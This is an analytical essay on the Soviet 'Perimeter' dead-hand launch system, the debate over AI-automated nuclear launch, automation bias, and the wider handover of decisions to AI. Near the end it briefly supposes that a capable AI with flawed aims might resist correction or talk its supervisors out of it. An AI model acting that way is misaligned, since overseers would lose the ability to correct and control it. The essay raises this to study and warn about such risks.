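Perimeter is normally off. In a crisis the General Staff turns it on by sending a message to a radio station in a bunker. The message contains part of the unlock codes, which are normally withheld from lower-ranking officers so that they can't launch on their own. The station can then issue a valid launch order without hearing from Moscow again. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), a *New York Times* article, placed the bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow.

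Sensors monitor for the light, ground shocks, radiation and air pressure of a nuclear explosion, and other devices check whether the bunker still has contact with the General Staff. Nicholas Thompson, who wrote about Perimeter for *Wired*, said in a radio interview carried by KPBS (2009) that the system shuts off if it does. If there have been explosions and contact is lost, a small crew in the bunker gains the ability to launch.

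A buried low-frequency antenna sends the launch order to command rockets as far as 600 miles away. Varfolomei Korobushin, a general who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, told Hines and colleagues that the silos for these rockets could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with more than 100 for Soviet land-based missiles in general. The rockets carry radio transmitters and fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, continuously broadcasting the launch order and the codes. Missiles in silos can then launch without crew action, and Blair wrote that truck-mounted missiles could too. Submarines and bombers can probably also receive the signal.

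The leaders could also have used the rockets while they were still alive. Rijmenants (2010), summarising what Kataev told interviewers, writes that the centre could order the rockets launched directly if an attack was on its way and there was no time for the normal launch procedure.

The best-documented example is a test on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart, and the test seemed unremarkable. Blair later worked out how the test worked by interviewing Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. The General Staff sent the activation message from a mock war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station ordered the launch of a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18,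 a heavy intercontinental missile, which left its silo and flew to the Kamchatka peninsula. Military Review's *System "Perimeter"* also describes a command rocket launching an SS-18 that month, although it names a different model of rocket.

The test showed that the radio relay worked, but it could not show how the sensors would perform in a war, because there was no nuclear explosion for them to detect. It therefore leaves open whether a machine or a person would have launched the command rocket.

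The United States had a partial counterpart in the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which put radio transmitters on Minuteman missiles so that Strategic Air Command could send orders after a nuclear attack. Danilevich said that the Soviet Union later built the same type of system. But his interviewer pointed out that someone had to push a button to launch the American rockets.

### How much of it was automatic?

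According to Blair's 1993 article, a small team in the bunker had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and everything else was "totally automated". Most accounts agree with Blair about what followed the launch of the command rockets, but they differ on what would have launched them. All the witnesses below held relevant posts, and Hines and colleagues interviewed all of them except Valery Yarynich.

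| Witness | Position | Account of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | Deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | Sensors would launch the command rockets and nobody had to push a button, but the system was off except in a crisis |
| Kataev | Central Committee adviser on defence industry | Sensors would launch the command rockets once the leaders had unblocked the system |
| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of a missile research institute, whose team designed the trigger | The chief of the General Staff rejected the design, and it "was never realized" |
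| Danilevich | General Staff adviser on doctrine | The command rockets existed, but the automatic version was too dangerous to develop |
| Yarynich | Missile forces colonel who worked on Perimeter | Partly automatic, with people in the bunker making the final decision |

Surikov's account is probably the most telling, since an engineer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own design. He told Hines and colleagues that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had turned the design down on Korobushin's advice. Nine months earlier, Korobushin had told the same interviewer that the automatic system was in place. If Surikov was right, Korobushin was describing a system he had helped to stop. The record of Korobushin's interview is a summary from notes of a roughly hour-long conversation, so there may have been a misunderstanding. Danilevich first seemed to describe an automatic launch after a massive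 attack, but a few minutes later he said that the idea had gone no further because it could cause an accidental war.

Yarynich had the closest practical knowledge of the system. West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that he was assigned to perfect a troubled, "partially automatic" system and succeeded. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action* (2009), which draws on Thompson's long conversations with him, also reports that the system was not totally automatic. In Hoffman's book, too, officers in the bunker make the decision.

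Outside experts have not settled whether the automatic trigger became operational. Burr and Savranskaya cite a 2002 book by Steven Zaloga and a 2003 article by Blair for the view that it did. The risk analyst Anthony Barrett cites Blair's 1995 book for the view that the Soviet Union only partly deployed the dead-hand procedures. Barrett's paper for the RAND Corporation, *False Alarms, True Dangers* (2016), is the most careful study of how the system might fail.

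The 2004 chapter describes another automatic design, a countdown that the Soviet leader would have started at the first signs of an attack. The command rockets would have launched unless a stop order arrived in time. The planners abandoned this design because they might have been unable to stop the countdown. The chapter concludes that "by all indications" Perimeter never had an automatic launch and that a person in a command centre has to order the rockets to launch. But its notes list Blair, Yarynich and Zaloga among its main sources and state that there is "almost no information" about the Russian command system, so it is not independent confirmation.

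Podvig's later work puts the important human decision much earlier, at the preliminary command. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces explains that this command makes a launch physically possible and also authorises the military to retaliate on its own under certain conditions, which include nuclear explosions on national territory and probably the loss of contact with the leaders. The command is therefore a form of predelegation that exists only in a crisis, and Perimeter is one of the channels for carrying out the resulting order.

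A person probably had to act before the command rockets were launched, but it is much less clear whether that person had any real choice. Yarynich's description and Blair's could both fit the same crew, depending on its orders, which have never become public. If an officer had to launch whenever the sensors indicated an attack and the telephones were silent, having a human in the loop would provide little protection.

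### Could a dead hand make war less likely?

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's Russian sources, argued that Perimeter made war less likely because a leader who is sure of retaliation can wait to see whether a warning is true. Predelegation might help for the same reason. Thompson accepted their argument, saying that Perimeter "was built to deter the Soviet Union" from acting on a false alarm. Barrett reports a similar view, that Perimeter mattered most for its effect on Soviet generals, who would have had less reason to press for a pre-emptive attack or a launch on warning.

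A reader commented on Podvig's site that the first warheads might have hit Moscow some minutes before others reached the missile silos further south. This makes the argument more plausible, because Perimeter could have used that interval to launch the silo missiles, which made waiting less risky.

However, there is hardly any evidence that Perimeter had this effect. It went on duty more than a year after Petrov's false alarm and the war scare of 1983, so it cannot have calmed anyone then. No public account describes a Soviet or Russian leader switching it on in a real crisis. The military also kept preparing to launch quickly. Korobushin boasted that an order from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds and that missiles were ready to fire in 60.

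Against the possible benefit stands the danger that Perimeter itself could set off a war. Barrett analysed this with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Leaving aside the question of whether the system is operational at all, the main path comes to

P(mistaken launch) = P(crisis) × P(switched on, given a crisis) × P(false signs of attack, given that it is on) × P(crew lets the launch proceed, given false signs)

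Barrett put no numbers on this path. Because the system stays off in calm periods, this kind of mistake can happen only in a crisis, and serious crises are rare. It also requires an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow and a loss of communications at about the same time.

Barrett lists meteorites among the possible causes of an apparent explosion. About eight asteroids a year explode with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT, and American satellites first recorded one over the Pacific in 1990 as a possible nuclear event. The danger is remote, however. If such explosions are spread evenly over the globe, the chance of one within 100 kilometres of Moscow during a two-week crisis is about 1 in 50,000, and the explosion would not produce the radiation of a nuclear weapon.

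A real nuclear explosion from an unexpected source is more worrying, because it could satisfy both conditions at once. In Barrett's scenario, Russia has switched Perimeter on during a crisis with NATO, and heavy traffic and cyberattacks are disrupting its communications. Terrorists then set off nuclear weapons near Washington and, two minutes later, near Moscow. The officer in the bunker feels the explosion near Moscow and sees that he has lost contact with headquarters, but he does not know about the attack near Washington. He can launch within the next hour but has no further information. An attack by a third country such as China could produce the same signs.

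If the crew know that the United States has weapons for disabling communications, they are more likely to mistake an ordinary breakdown for the start of an attack. Barrett therefore suggests that Washington consider not developing such weapons further.

So Perimeter lowers the overall risk only if it reduces the chance of leaders launching on a false alarm by more than it increases the chance of a mistaken launch from the bunker. If the leaders would otherwise launch on warning, Perimeter may well lower the risk, and Barrett cites Blair's 1995 book for the view that a dead hand could be less dangerous than launch on warning. If they already intended to wait for explosions, as Podvig believes, the gain is smaller and depends on whether they would have kept to that intention in a crisis without Perimeter.

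### A deterrent that nobody knew about

In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the title character complains that a secret doomsday machine cannot deter anyone. The Soviet Union nevertheless kept Perimeter secret. George Shultz was the American secretary of state when it went on duty, and nobody told him about it. Thompson gave three reasons for the secrecy. The Soviet authorities were secretive by habit and did not even tell their own arms negotiators. If the Americans had known about the system, they might have found a way to disable or trick it. And the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, who did know about it.

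The last of these fits the argument that Perimeter made peace safer, but habit and fear of sabotage would explain the secrecy just as well. Soviet leaders also cared about what Washington believed. Danilevich said that officials at every level had publicly threatened full retaliation for a single nuclear weapon, even though in practice they would have met to discuss what to do. Given those threats, it is odd that they hid a system that could have made retaliation more certain.

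In his 1993 article, Blair argued that predelegation had given the United States a rough equivalent of Perimeter, "with less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority". American commanders could retaliate under much the same conditions as the bunker crew.

The comparison with American predelegation is a good one, but the risks differ between peacetime and a crisis. An American commander held the authority every day, whereas the bunker crew could do nothing until the General Staff switched the system on, so the Soviet arrangement was probably safer in peacetime. Once a crisis had begun, a four-star general with a staff and several sources of information was better able to recognise a mistake than a few officers underground.

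### Perimeter's condition up to 2026

Russian officers have said several times that Perimeter still exists. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the missile forces, told a Russian newspaper that it was on duty. In November 2018 Viktor Yesin, who had been chief of the missile forces' main staff in the 1990s, gave an interview, and the Interfax news agency wrote in the headline of its report that Perimeter "has been modernized". Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized* translates the report. None of these statements gives technical details that an outsider could check.

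Independent accounts broadly agree with them. The 2004 chapter reported that Russia had moved the command rockets to a version of the SS-25, a mobile missile, and that Perimeter had become a reserve communication channel. In 2009 Thompson's sources told him that Perimeter was still in place but was no longer central to Russian strategy and was not on hair-trigger alert.

More recent statements add little. In 2020 Vladimir Putin told officials to keep upgrading the nuclear command system, "no matter how modern and advanced" it already was. The Moscow Times (2020) mentioned Perimeter in its story about the meeting, but cited only "reports" that it would launch missiles automatically. In July 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev invoked the Dead Hand as a threat in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, without revealing how the system works or whether it was on.

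Some claims about Perimeter go well beyond the evidence. The Soviet Union began building a very deep command post under Yamantau, a mountain in the Urals, and the 2004 chapter suggests that it may have been intended to house a system for guaranteeing a launch. The post was apparently still unfinished in 1997, and nobody has shown that it houses Perimeter. There is also no good public evidence that Russia has since added the automatic trigger that Akhromeev reportedly refused.

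The poor state of Russia's warning satellites may make Perimeter more important now than it was in 2009. A leader who distrusts the warning system has more reason to wait for explosions, and so more reason to want a way to retaliate after them. Barrett noted in 2016 that some Russian analysts favoured developing the dead hand further because they doubted that enough of Russia's nuclear forces would survive an American first strike.

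## Proposals to automate launch with AI, and the wider case for handing decisions to machines

Similar doubts about surviving a first strike have led two American deterrence specialists to propose a dead hand for the United States. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that the country may need an automated response system based on artificial intelligence. They repeated the argument in 2024 in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

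They argue that newer weapons could leave a president too little time to learn of an attack, choose a response and send the order. Ballistic missiles already leave half an hour at most. A RAND engineer whom they quote estimates that a hypersonic cruise missile, which can fly at about five times the speed of sound, would take perhaps six minutes to reach its target. Stealthy cruise missiles could destroy parts of the command system before anyone noticed them. Under the proposal, the president would choose the responses beforehand. An AI system would detect an attack, match it to one of those responses and order the launch.

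Lowther and McGiffin also considered three alternatives. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, such as mobile missiles, but it would have to rethink its modernisation plans and accept many American deaths before it responded. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack was coming, an option they called "antithetical to American values". Or it could place missiles close to its adversaries, so that both sides had equally little time to respond and more reason to negotiate. They admitted that AI has failed often and said their main concern, whichever remedy Washington chose, was the shrinking time to respond.

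Their system would follow orders written in advance, as in Eisenhower's instructions, and launch on sensor data alone, without the person the Soviet Union probably kept in Perimeter's bunker. Despite the title, it would not be a dead hand in the usual sense, because it would not wait for the leaders to die or for a bomb to explode. Every objection to launching on warning therefore applies to it, with the added problem that no president would be there to question the warning.

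### Is there really less time?

Less than a month later, O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that the new Russian weapons change little. A hypersonic glide vehicle is hard to track, but over a long distance it is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so the president gets more warning. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo could destroy a port but not Strategic Command, which is far inland in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but they have been for decades. O'Brien thought Russia had built the new weapons mainly to get past American missile defences.

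Speed matters only if the United States would lose its ability to retaliate by waiting, and some of its missile submarines are always at sea. Their crews would still need an order, so O'Brien suggested mobile command posts, a presidential plane that can refuel in the air, or a "Letter of Last Resort", sealed instructions that British prime ministers leave aboard their submarines. The letter is a form of predelegation, but a person writes it and another carries it out.

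The problem is harder for Britain and France, which have small arsenals and are closer to Russia. Even for them, JAPCC (2024), a journal article from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, concludes that a secure second-strike capability may be the only workable answer to hypersonic weapons. A government whose nuclear forces can survive an attack has time to find out whether the warheads were nuclear before it responds.

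The submarines seem to me to defeat the argument that launch must be automated for speed. They do not remove the danger of decapitation, but if an attack could cut the link to the submarines, the remedy is a more reliable link rather than automated launch.

### What would the machine learn from?

Nobody has data from a real nuclear war between two nuclear states. Lowther and McGiffin themselves pointed out that AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go through repeated practice, which nuclear conflict does not allow. Designers could use simulations, but these would reflect the designers' guesses about what an attack would look like. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that crisis data differ from peacetime data, so a system that had worked well for years could fail in a crisis.

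O'Brien noted that Go players can always see where the pieces are. In a crisis, an enemy would feed false data to the sensors, and in a conventional war it might destroy satellites and communications that also serve the nuclear forces. He doubted that a computer could cope with such ambiguity. That objection is weaker now, because AI has become far better at handling messy information since 2019. But a more capable system still has no record of real attacks to learn from, and an enemy can still try to deceive it. Its designers would also face the always/never dilemma, since a system that ignored doubtful signals might miss the fast attack it was built for, while a more sensitive one might launch by mistake.

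Hacking adds to both dangers. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, warn that a third party might fake an attack to start a war between its enemies, or that an attacker might disable the system before striking. They also think a machine-learning system may be more prone to error than one with fixed rules, such as Perimeter, because the machine-learning system's reasoning is harder to inspect.

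### Threats that are believable because nobody can take them back

An automated launch system might also appeal to a government that wants to seize territory, because it could make the government's nuclear threats more believable. Nuclear threats against another nuclear state are usually hard to believe, since carrying them out would invite destruction. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, apparently hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought back.

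The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel should win, since only the other can now avoid the crash. An automatic launch system would serve the same purpose. According to a passage quoted in War on the Rocks, the more automatic the response, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions". Authorising a general in advance to fire works similarly, but the general may still refuse.

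An automated system never fully commits a leader to retaliate, because the leader has to switch it on and may be able to switch it off. It also deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the theory with three survey experiments. Respondents read that in 2030 Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In this scenario, Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected such an attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the arrangement.

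| Respondents | Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO defied the threat | Support for defying the threat | Perceived chance of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 UK adults, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower | About 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 UK adults, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

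In the 2023 study, automation raised the share of people strongly opposed to defying Putin from 10.9 to 20 percent, though between 42 and 47 percent still supported defying him, depending on the version. Automation did not significantly change how threatening Russia seemed, or views on military spending and nuclear disarmament, perhaps because any nuclear threat already had strong effects. For the 2024 study of the public, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence stating that a computer "would make the final decision". The effect on credibility remained, but the effect on backing down was no longer significant.

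Because the sample was small, each MP read both versions, in random order. Their answers don't fit the theory well. It predicts that people back down from an automated threat because they believe it more, but the MPs believed both threats equally and were still less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, or may have thought that an unprecedented machine gave them a better excuse to back down.

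Backing down is worthwhile only to the extent that it reduces the risk. In the 2023 results, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed Putin's line, and the perceived chance of an accident by about 13 points if NATO did not. If respondents read the two questions in the same way, automation did not widen the gap between the risks of defying Putin and of giving in. A careful strategist would therefore have had no more reason to give in than before, unless giving in would get the system switched off. Respondents may have been influenced more by fear of the machine than by calculation.

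Surveys like these can show that a change of wording shifts opinions, because chance decided which version people saw, or saw first, but not what a cabinet would do with missiles on alert. Few of the MPs would take part in that decision. Each of the three surveys also used a single scenario and citizens of only one country. They probably differ most from a real crisis in the confirmation by intelligence. Schwartz and Horowitz accept in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that a real government would struggle to prove it had automated its launch system, since it would not share the code and would have every reason to bluff. They call their effects "meaningful but modest", and argue that even an uncertain claim might frighten an opponent. I think the experiments make it plausible that governments would be tempted to automate launch, but don't show that they would gain from it.

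### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, took this as evidence of a growing international consensus. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call China's commitment a valuable first step. But New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* describes the agreement as "low-hanging fruit", since national leaders are unlikely to want to give this particular decision to a computer.

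Britain and France have also made some public commitment to human control, but Russia, the one country known to have built a dead hand, has not. According to the Asia Research Institute's *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t*, Moscow refused until January 2025 to discuss measures to reduce nuclear risk, including those on AI, unless the talks also covered Ukraine.

In July 2024 Senator Edward Markey proposed an amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. Congress instead enacted a weaker provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, which states that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Because the provision omits "informing", a machine could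 supply everything the president knows about an attack without violating the principle, as long as people carried out the order.

The Pentagon's general policy on AI has moved towards speed. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes the phrase "speed wins" from a January memo by Pete Hegseth, who runs the department. In June Donald Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the directive, someone can assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then acts alone, so a person need not control each shot. By that standard, a Soviet general who switched on a fully automatic Perimeter might have exercised enough human judgement.

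Recent proposals try to make the promises more specific. In August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz called for a binding treaty against automated launch, which each country would also write into its own law, though they doubt that anyone could verify compliance. In October the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to add safeguards to the 2027 defence bill. In November the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* argued that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

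### How a human decision becomes a formality

On the Lawfare podcast, the journalist Joshua Keating asked what it means to have a human in the loop if that person gets all their information from AI. The question is already practical. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command described AI as "integral" to the command's mission of interpreting vast amounts of data, according to Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence and office work. But intelligence and planning also shape what a president would see in a crisis.

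Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. Suppose a system combines satellite, radar and intelligence reports and displays a 97 percent chance of attack. The officers who brief the president have a few minutes and no way to produce their own estimate. Disagreeing is harder than agreeing, because an officer who agrees can cite the system's output as the reason. The president then approves a response that the system has also ranked, so people have made every decision without any of them checking the warning.

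A simple model shows how this could cancel the benefit of a better system. If the system gives *f* false alarms a year and people reject a share *r* of them, the number of mistaken launches a year is *f*(1 − *r*). If people reject 99 percent of false alarms from an unreliable system, the rate is 0.01*f*. If a new system cuts false alarms tenfold, but people trust it more and reject only 80 percent, the rate becomes 0.1*f* × 0.2, or 0.02*f*, which is twice as high. These figures are invented, but Podvig described the same mechanism for warning systems in general.

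Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI could flood leaders with information and speed up escalation even while people still formally make the decisions. Something similar but milder happened in the stock market in 2010, when automated trading helped wipe out about a trillion dollars of value within minutes before the market recovered.

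There is also a good case for using AI to help analysts. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a nuclear storage site in the Arctic and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. O'Brien argues that an AI system that linked the photographs in time would have warned Washington that an invasion of Cuba might meet nuclear weapons. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* similarly expects AI to help distinguish real attacks from false alarms. Faster analysis could leave a president more of the available time to think.

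Whether it would do so depends on how the command system uses the time saved. Planners who want a prompt launch could use that time to launch sooner. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that experience may also reduce automation bias, and that states confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways. The most useful safeguard would probably be to have some officers read the raw sensor data before they see the machine's conclusion, as an independent check. NORAD staff did something similar in 1979.

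### From cyber conflict to general AI

Feaver and Geers apply the argument about predelegation to cyber conflict. A cyberattack can do its damage before anyone has briefed a minister, so commanders have reason to want authority in advance. The danger depends on what that authority allows. Letting software block a hostile connection to its owner's network resembles the air-defence rule of 1956, and a mistake usually does little harm. Striking back at a foreign computer is riskier, because attackers often work through machines that belong to someone else. Lay had the same worry in 1958 about commanders who assumed that an unidentified submarine was Soviet.

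*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies a similar argument to whole societies. Governments and companies have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given ordinary people some influence over them. As AI becomes cheaper and more capable, an organisation that insists on human decisions may lose to a rival that does not. Each handover can make sense by itself, but together they could leave people with too little influence to reverse them, even if no AI system seeks power.

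The Institute for Law & AI suggests that if advanced AI made it possible to assassinate a president with drones, the United States might delegate launch authority and more nuclear states might build dead-hand systems.

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much authority to hand over to AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

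According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

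The nuclear case shows that Amodei's distinction, though useful, is incomplete. Launching missiles in response to an attack is a task, and a narrower one than driving. People object to automating it because a single error could kill millions and nobody could correct it. Driverless cars also make errors, but engineers can learn from millions of journeys and withdraw a faulty version.

Handing decisions to general AI resembles building a dead hand in several ways. In both cases, whoever removes the slow human step gains an advantage in speed, and fear of a rival makes caution look dangerous. Authority is also hard to take back in both. Eisenhower had meant launch authority for a handful of commanders, but Felt's subordinates in the Pacific received it too. Similarly, a company that has dismissed its experts cannot easily resume making the decisions they used to make.

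A dead hand carries out one fixed order in one contingency, and the main danger is that it could misread what has happened. A general AI system would make judgements continually on many subjects, so it could go wrong through mistaken aims as well as mistaken facts. Unlike a seismic sensor, a capable system with flawed aims might also resist correction or talk its supervisors out of it. In other respects general AI is the easier case. Most of its decisions are individually small, people can test it on real examples, and a society that notices a bad trend may have years to respond, whereas a bunker crew might have an hour.

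A nuclear state that fears being too slow can send submarines to sea and then wait safely. But a company or government that fears falling behind in AI has no equivalent protection, so it can wait safely only if its rivals agree to wait too.
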